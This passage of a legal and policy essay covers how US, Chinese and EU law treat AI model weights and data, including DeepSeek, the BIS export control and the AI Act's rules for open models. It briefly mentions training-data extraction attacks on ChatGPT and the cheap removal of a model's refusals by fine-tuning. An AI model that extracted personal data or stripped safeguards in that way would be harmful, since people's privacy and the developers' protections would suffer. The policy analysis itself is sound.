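The GDPR protects individuals and covers personal data of every kind, with stricter conditions for some, such as health and genetic data. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, aims more narrowly to keep certain governments from using Americans' data for espionage, blackmail or military research. It named six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies and people with close ties to them.

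The rule applies once a year's dealings with the same foreign party involve data on more than a set number of people or devices. The threshold is 100 Americans for human genomic data; 1,000 for biometric identifiers and for certain other large-scale biological measurements, such as those of proteins; 1,000 devices for precise location data; 10,000 people for health or financial data; and 100,000 people for combinations of ordinary identifiers. Data still count if they are encrypted or have had names removed.

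An American company may not sell data above these thresholds to a covered buyer. It may hire a covered firm as a supplier, for example to store health records, if it follows federal security requirements that keep the firm from reading the data. It may not do so for bulk genomic data, the related biological measurements, or human samples from which someone could derive them. The rule has exemptions, including one for federally funded research. It also excludes data that anyone can already get from open repositories, including open biological databases. As under the export rules, a laboratory that screens its users may face a restriction that it would avoid by lawfully posting the data openly.

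In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to it worldwide, including to its parent. Selling access to a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, but the sale is prohibited if the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the health records. The rule can therefore cover a hosted model whose weights never leave the United States.

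China controls outbound data with several laws, chiefly the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data", a category that depends on national security and the public interest. It also needs the assessment if it has sent abroad the personal information of more than a million people since the start of the year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Smaller exports of sensitive information, and exports of ordinary information about 100,000 to a million people, require either a certificate or a standard contract filed with the authorities. Exports of ordinary information about fewer than 100,000 people require none of these. Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment regardless of how many people the data covers.

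Chinese officials count remote access as an export, so a company exports data if an engineer in Singapore can query its database in Shanghai. BIS, by contrast, had said that a foreigner who ran a program on an American server received no export of the software. Both 2021 laws also forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A cloud company with servers in Shanghai can therefore face much the same conflict over an American warrant as one with servers in Frankfurt. Draft rules of October 2026 would add limits on models trained on sensitive data.

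### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot app and publishes the weights of its main models. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters, records that Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025 for lack of information about its use of personal data, while the French and Dutch authorities began to examine it. South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025 and allowed them again at the end of April.

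The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gives the fullest legal account of the DeepSeek case. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, but it offered its app in German to people in Germany, so the GDPR applied. It collected everything users typed or uploaded, along with their location and device details, and stored it in China. The European Commission has not approved China as a destination for personal data, and the commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. She cited the Chinese authorities' wide access to company data and users' lack of enforceable rights.

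Under earlier EDPB guidelines, people who give their own data directly to a foreign company do not make a "transfer", because no company has exported the data. The Berlin authority therefore relied on a later step, in which DeepSeek passed the data to other firms in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf.

In May 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app in Germany, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to decide whether to block it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores judge complex privacy disputes, and that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it stays lawful in another. But an authority has few ways to put pressure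 on a company with no European office. It can fine a company that has one directly, although that is not quick either. The Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China, and in June 2026 it was reconsidering the accompanying ban on those transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

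Suppose a clinic in Berlin downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a rented server in Germany to summarise doctors' notes. The weights can't transmit data themselves, so no data reaches China unless the clinic's other software sends it there.

| Legal problem | DeepSeek's app | The same weights on the clinic's German server |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of users' data to China | Yes; the ground for the Berlin action | Gone |
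| Access by a foreign government | Chinese authorities | American authorities, if a company under US jurisdiction controls the server |
| Responsibility for the data in prompts | DeepSeek, which has no EU office | The clinic, which the authority can inspect and fine |
| Legal basis for using patients' data | Needed | Still needed, with strict conditions for health data |
| Personal data in the training material | Unresolved | Unresolved; the clinic must make its own enquiries |
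| False statements about real people | Possible; DeepSeek can change the model | Possible; the clinic must filter or retrain it |

The Berlin authority's finding would not stop the clinic, since it concerned where the app sent data, not how DeepSeek trained the model. Some government bans also cover only the service. The Czech government, for instance, barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's services. But Taiwan's worry about censorship could apply to the weights as well, because any slant the model learned in training comes with the download.

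### Can weights be personal data?

The clinic's legal position is simpler if the weights contain no personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that a language model's weights never contain any. The model splits text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and it keeps only numbers that describe how likely each token is to follow others. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data because they serve to identify a person or something that belongs to them, but tokens do not identify anyone.

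Researchers have nonetheless made models reproduce personal details from their training data. The Hamburg authority answered that a match may be coincidence, and that proving otherwise requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. Under the Court's case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority thought extraction attacks might be unlawful and take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people have no right to have a model corrected or erased, though they have rights over its inputs and outputs. It also concluded that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

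The argument about tokens seems weak, because the separate letters in a telephone directory don't identify anyone either. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on how advanced the attacks are. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose work the EDPB later cited, recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they checked the results against text they had gathered from the web.

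The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the general rule. The Board said that information can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even when it is stored as numbers that only a machine can read. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that person's data from the weights or obtain it by querying the model. Authorities must judge each case individually, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The developer must document its claim that the model is anonymous.

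The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. It regards the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so the answer depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in each use of the model. The Court of Justice has not ruled on weights. In November 2026 one of its advocates general, Maciej Szpunar, gave a non-binding opinion on internet addresses, summarised in Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims*. He thought that an address could be personal data for a recipient able to identify the user, and also for the sender if it knew or should have known that the recipient could do so. By analogy, a developer might have to consider what the most skilled person who downloads its weights can extract.

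Under the EDPB's approach, publishing a model makes its anonymity harder to show. The Board contrasts an internal model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out home addresses does not protect against someone who has the weights. Good test results show resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The Hamburg authority had noted that developers improve their defences after each new attack, but they can do this only for copies they still control.

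If the weights do contain personal data, a European company that runs them must itself make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, and it cannot ignore a finding by a court or an authority. The riskier the use, the closer the check should be, so the clinic would have to do more than a shop that uses the model to write advertisements. Purely personal use at home falls outside the GDPR.

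An authority that finds a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer, order it to delete part of the data or retrain, and in a serious case order it to erase the model. The developer would then ordinarily have to tell those who had received the weights, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. If people downloaded the weights anonymously from a public site, the developer may not know who they are.

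However, publication may not count as a transfer abroad. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a Swedish woman who put personal data on a website had not transferred the data to every country where people could read the site, since otherwise the rules on transfers would apply to the whole internet. The case concerned an older law and a small parish website, and the Court might treat a large model differently. If the reasoning holds, a European developer would need a legal ground to send weights containing personal data to a company in China, but might not need one to post them where that company could download them.

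## 2019–2025: publishing model weights, and the first export control on them

Until January 2025, no American export rule mentioned model weights, and developers could freely publish unclassified ones under section 734.7. Any restrictions came from developers, who could withhold a model, choose who received it, or set conditions on its use.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and a Chinese military chatbot

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story from its opening sentence. OpenAI published only a small version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-weight model because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and shared the bigger ones with a few research groups under written agreements. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

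*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the partners' work. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so on this measure the last step of the release made little difference. The delay had already lost much of its purpose by then, because in August two computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's agreements with its partners could not prevent this, because the two did not need OpenAI's weights.

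In February 2023 Meta tried to choose who received LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies, but BitTorrent users pass files directly to one another, so no central host could remove the files.

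The licence was a contract between Meta and the researchers who had accepted it, so it did not bind people who downloaded the leaked files. Meta could still claim copyright against them, but American copyright law requires a human author, and it is doubtful whether numbers set by a training program have one. Selecting recipients had limited access only until one of them, or someone with access to a recipient's copy, broke the terms.

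From July 2023 Meta published its Llama models under a licence that allowed most commercial uses but prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They claimed that it beat some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters found no statement that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

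Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but could do little else about it. A few days later it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, the licence had restrained the American defence industry more effectively than the Chinese army, because Meta could sue a contractor such as Lockheed Martin in an American court.

### The NTIA's test of marginal risk

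In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict published weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, answered in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

The NTIA asked how much risk publishing a model's weights adds, compared with closed models and older technology such as search engines. An open-weight model that explains how to culture a bacterium poses little marginal risk if a textbook explains it equally well, but more if the textbook leaves out the difficult step and closed models would refuse the request.

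People were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The evidence that open models raised the risk of biological attacks was much weaker. In a RAND exercise published that January, teams planned attacks with and without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount. But the exercise tested the models of 2023, and planning is only part of carrying out an attack. The NTIA also considered the benefits of open models to competition, independent safety research and users who did not want to send their data to a developer.

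The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report, "Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights", concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open model weights or ruling out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one.

Waiting is risky because nobody can recall a published model. If a study finds a year after a model's release that it is dangerous, a restriction can apply only to later models. The NTIA's approach partly reduces this risk, because closed models have usually reached a given ability before open ones, and the government can study them during the interval. This works only if the interval is long enough to run the tests and write a rule. If marginal risk is measured against the last model published, and each new model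 is only slightly more capable, no single release adds much risk, though the series may add a great deal.

### Are weights speech?

A ban on publishing weights would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Opponents would start with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, in which appeals courts treated encryption source code as protected expression. Researchers publish weights partly so that others can study how a model represents a fact or check its developer's claims. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was pharmacies' prescription records. A licensing system would be a prior restraint and would give officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

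Another argument is that restricting model weights can burden the speech of people who use the models, such as writers and political campaigns, even if the weights themselves express nothing. It draws on a Supreme Court decision that struck down a special tax on ink and paper because the tax burdened newspapers.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejected a general free-speech right to publish weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that people do not use weights to communicate with one another the way programmers use source code. Judges could still protect particular uses, such as research.

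Even a court that accepted weights as speech might uphold a restriction on them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, including the object code that *Bernstein* had left aside. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In an August 2025 decision on files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, declined to treat all code as protected and required a closer look at what the code was for and how people used it.

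The case against a general right to publish weights seems stronger, since almost everyone who downloads weights wants to run them. The argument about prior restraint is harder to dismiss, because a rule that required a licence for every large model, with no deadline for a decision and no appeal to a court, could be challenged even if a narrow ban on one demonstrably dangerous model could not. BIS avoided the question by excluding published weights from its first control on weights.

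### The January 2025 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before Biden left office. Most of it concerned chip exports, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations (FLOPs). These would have been the first export controls on model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

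BIS controlled weights in particular because other parts of a model, such as its basic design, are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing equivalent weights takes thousands of advanced chips. It also feared that a single diversion would be irreversible, since weights are easy to copy and whoever holds them can more easily remove the model's safeguards.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for what a model could do, which it considered reasonable because, for a given design, more training generally produces a more capable model. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

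Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused except for exports to 18 listed partners of the United States, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those countries or the United States could have used an exception, called AIA, to store weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. For example, a Californian developer could have stored its model in a Japanese company's data centre in Brazil without applying for a licence, but would have needed one, which BIS would normally have refused, to use a Brazilian company's data centre there.

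*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the regulations, sets out the exception's security conditions, which would have applied from January 2026. The company had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow interface built for a purpose such as answering questions. Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted.

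Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over foreign models trained on controlled American chips. If a French company had trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips, it would generally have needed a licence to send the weights to an Indian company. It would not have needed one for every transfer, because France was a listed partner and AIA covered many transfers. BIS justified its claim by arguing that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

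The rule placed no new restrictions on foreign customers' use of the most advanced models through websites and programming interfaces. The licence requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by American companies or by companies from the partner countries. *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this exemption as one for permanent, regular employees. A Chinese engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could therefore have worked with its weights without an export licence under this control.

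### Which closed models would have escaped

The entry did not cover published weights, whatever their size. BIS also excluded closed models that were no better than models anyone could download, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The cut-off was the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model, using the most efficient published training methods. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this exclusion did not yet raise the threshold.

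Suppose a developer then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that it was the most capable open model, and that no published method could have matched it with fewer operations. The export control would not have applied to closed models trained with fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations.

A company could fine-tune a published model and keep the new weights secret without bringing them under the entry, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the cut-off, whichever was higher. With a cut-off of 3 × 10^26, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

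| Closed model | Operations counted | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 2 × 10^26 | No; below the cut-off of 3 × 10^26 |
| Trained from scratch | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The published model plus 7 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | 3.7 × 10^26 | No; the extra training is within the allowance |
| The published model plus 8 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A smaller published model (10^26) plus 10^26 of further training | 2 × 10^26 | No; the extra training exceeds the allowance, but the total is below the cut-off |
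| Trained with 1.5 × 10^26, largely on the unpublished output of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 | At least 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last row reflects a provision against copying a large model by training another on its answers. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data and, unless the other model's weights were published, the operations used to train that model.

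The cut-off is lower if the published model was trained inefficiently. For example, if published methods could have produced an equally capable model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, the cut-off drops to that number and the fine-tuning allowance to 4.5 × 10^25, so the first, third and fifth models in the table become controlled. A company could work out the cut-off from official guidance or ask BIS to classify its model. BIS added that the cut-off should not fall as training methods improved, so that companies could rely on it.

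The drafting left some doubt about the size of the allowance. It was 25 per cent of the operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry had two notes with that number. One described the cut-off. The other explained how to count a model's training operations, so the allowance might instead be a quarter of the operations used to train whichever model the company had started from. Both readings give the same limit if the company started from the 3 × 10^26 model. But if it added 7 × 10^25 operations to a published model that had taken 2.4 × 10^26, the new model would not be controlled under the first reading, which sets the limit at 7.5 × 10^25, and would be controlled under the second, which sets it at 6 × 10^25.

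BIS's introduction to the rule gave the fixed minimum as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself gave 2.5 × 10^25. The difference does not affect these examples, because a quarter of any cut-off above 10^26 is larger than either figure.

### Did leaving out published weights make the control pointless?

The export control exempted published weights, so a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a hospital in Brazil could have posted them online, where anyone could download them, including the hospital and the Chinese army. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exempting published weights undermines such controls. It points out that the controls focus on the expensive work of creating a model, while fine-tuning an existing one for a specialised use, including a military one, can cost as little as $200. ChatBIT fits this argument, since its makers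 needed only a free model and a modest set of examples.

But the Chinese army could not have downloaded a model that its developer kept secret. BIS assessed that the best closed models were more capable than the best open ones, and it controlled only the closed models that exceeded the open ones. A developer that had spent heavily on such a model would rarely give it away just to avoid a licence application. The government could therefore try to protect these models without first deciding what to do about open ones.

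This defence depends on the size of the lead. If open models caught up, the cut-off would rise and the control would cover fewer models, or none. BIS accepted that result, because weights no better than a free download need no protection. It also chose not to control publication because it judged that the benefits currently outweighed the risks. Small companies and independent researchers used open models for work that large developers neglected, such as translation and safety testing. Citing the NTIA, BIS said the government would keep watching the risks and consider what to do if they grew.

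The control also gave limited protection against theft. The security conditions could have made theft harder, but under the AIA exception they applied only to weights that a company sent abroad, so a developer that kept its only copy in Virginia did not have to meet them. If someone stole that copy, sending it abroad without a licence would have been an additional offence, but the licence requirement would not have stopped the transfer.

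The control would have had the most effect on deliberate transfers to foreign data centres and on copies kept there to serve foreign customers. Those are real risks, and the exclusion for published weights did not remove them. The control also did not protect against a developer choosing to publish a dangerous model, which an adversary could exploit more easily than it could steal an unpublished one.

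### DeepSeek R1 and the decision not to enforce

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under the MIT licence. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, a closed model. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 the month before.

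R1 was outside the control because its weights were public, but it would also have been far too small. In the simplest case, the rule's method counts six operations per weight for each token, or piece of training data. Two are for processing the token and four are for adjusting the weights afterwards. The total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. DeepSeek had built R1 from its V3 model, which used 37 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The additional training that turned V3 into R1 was small by comparison.

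R1 weakened the case for counting training operations, though it was consistent with BIS's statement that foreign models below the threshold would be available. A reasoning model gains some of its ability from computation it does while answering questions, which the count leaves out. R1 also came much closer to the best closed models than its training total would have suggested. More training still helps when the method stays the same, but a fixed threshold becomes less informative as methods improve. Because R1 came from China, even a complete American ban on publishing weights would not have kept it off the internet.

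Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Steptoe, the Trump administration also argued that the rule would have damaged relations with other countries.

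BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, without giving a date or saying what it would contain. The law firm Baker McKenzie warned soon afterwards, in a post titled *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, that this was not yet a formal repeal. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, although no developer had ever had to comply with it.

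## 2024–2026: the EU AI Act and open models from outside the EU

Unlike the American control on weights, which exempted published models, the European Union's AI Act covers them, including those that foreign developers publish. The Act, which became law in August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. It does not require a licence to send weights into or out of the EU. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

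The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines do not bind companies or the Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

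### When a file on a public site is on the European market

A provider is anyone, wherever they are located, who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the EU market by offering access through an app or a programming interface, or by uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU. The provider is the developer that uploads the files, not the website that hosts them. A Chinese company that posts its weights on Hugging Face can therefore have duties under EU law even if it has no European customers. The supply must be commercial, so a student who posts a model as a hobby may fall outside the rules,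 but a company that gives its weights away to attract business probably does not.

The Court of Justice took a narrower view of online publication in the data protection case *Lindqvist*, but it has not yet decided whether uploading weights places a model on the EU market.

### The exemptions for open models

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption covers finished products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. Article 5 bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation. Article 50 requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine, so an open-source chatbot gets little from the exemption. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exception "surprisingly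 limited".

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 54(6) exempts foreign providers of open models from appointing an authorised representative in the EU. Both exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that its abilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule.

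| Duty of a foreign provider | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
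| Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattack | No | Yes |

The copyright and training-summary duties remain because, as the Commission notes, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

Some of the systemic-risk duties are hard to apply to published weights. Protecting weights from theft matters before release but has little point once anyone can download them. The provider must also keep reducing risks throughout the model's life, although it cannot change the copies that other people run.

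The threshold also leaves out some capable models. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took only about a third of the operations that trigger the presumption. When a small model learns from a larger one's answers, its developer must count the operations used to generate those answers, unless the answers are publicly accessible, but not the operations used to train the larger model. The abandoned American rule would have required developers to count both in some cases. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are great enough.

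A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission expects the standard for the most advanced models to rise as the leading models improve, which may help open developers whose models are some months behind. Such a model could still be as dangerous as a closed model that was classified as posing systemic risk the year before.

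### What the Commission accepts as an open licence

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require large companies to get separate permission. A developer may check users' identities for security but must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

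The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It loses the exemptions if it offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded website, or if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, except strictly for security. It can sell optional support or a premium version as long as the open model remains usable without them. On this reading, the MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1 would qualify.

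Meta's Llama licences require any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask for separate permission. Meta also withheld the licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images, released in September 2024, and for Llama 4, released in April 2025, from people living in the EU and companies based there.

Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid becoming a provider by ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products that other companies intend to sell there. If a company nonetheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider and may have to summarise training data it has never seen.

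Meta's exclusion is probably too narrow to shift responsibility in this way. Its terms allow people in the EU to use products that others build on its models, so a company in Texas could put Llama 4 in an app and sell the app in Paris without breaking the restriction. Meta would then seem to remain the provider, even though it refuses to license the same model to a company in Paris.

### A Chinese model in a German product

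Suppose that in October 2026 a company in Hangzhou publishes a language model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The company uses the MIT licence, does not exclude the EU and names no representative there. A firm in Munich downloads the weights, uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune them on insurance documents, and sells the result to German insurers as an office assistant.

The Hangzhou company is the model's provider. Because the model is above the threshold, the open licence does not exempt the company from any of the duties in the table. It should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, which may have been before training began. It should also have appointed a representative before posting the files, so it has already broken the Act.

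Under the Commission's test, the Munich firm also becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the operations used to train the original model. Here a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, more than a hundred times what the firm used. If the developer has not disclosed the total and the firm cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, still far more than the firm used.

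The firm therefore has duties as the provider of an AI system, but not as a model provider. It must inform people that they are dealing with AI and put a machine-readable mark on any text the assistant generates. If the firm later sells a version that ranks job applicants, it will also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The GDPR applies separately to any personal data the assistant handles.

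The Munich firm is entitled to information about the model's abilities and limits. If the Hangzhou company does not provide it, the firm can complain to the European Commission through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm whose product depends on the model may not want to complain.

If the Hangzhou company had clearly excluded the EU, the Munich firm would have become the provider of the whole model, no matter how little of it the firm had changed. The firm would have had to assess and reduce the systemic risks itself, without access to the developer's training records.

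Comparing training operations is a poor way to find dangerous modifications, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. The Commission set the limit at a third partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This suggests that the developer should allow for smaller changes in its own assessment. For an open model, that would include testing what it can do after someone removes its refusals.

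### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require the provider to reduce its risks. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission may also ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

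The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions.

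Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright questions (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), while Mondaq reports more than thirty in the copyright group alone. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A request is a preliminary step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

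Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. His firm sells representative services, but his reading fits the text of the Act for models above the threshold.

The AI Office may have too few staff for its work. When enforcement began, it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

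### What a recall could achieve

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting customers to return it or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do both by switching off European access. The Hangzhou company could delete its files from Hugging Face and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it had no way to disable copies people had already downloaded. The MIT licence also has no clause for withdrawing permission.

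A recall would still affect businesses. Cloud companies would probably stop offering the model in Europe, and German insurers might refuse to buy a product based on it. Someone who wanted the model for a cyberattack could keep using a private copy, or get one from a website outside the EU. A recall would therefore reduce lawful use more than criminal use.

The Hangzhou company might also ignore the order, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine if the company has no assets in the EU. Losing the European market would matter more to a developer that sells hosted access there than to one that only gives away weights. The Commission's best chance to reduce the danger from an open model is before publication, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it.

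### Is the exemption too narrow or too wide?

People who work with open-source software tend to find the Act's exemption for open systems too narrow. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, describes it as largely formal. Developers of open models must still write a copyright policy and a training summary, which may be a burden for a small team that earns nothing from its model.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says the Act's open-source exemptions exist because open source benefits research, innovation and economic growth. The Commission also defends the exemptions on the ground that published weights and information about a model's design and use already provide much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to secure. This argument works better for a model's design than for its testing, since a developer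 can publish the weights without saying which dangerous abilities it tested for.

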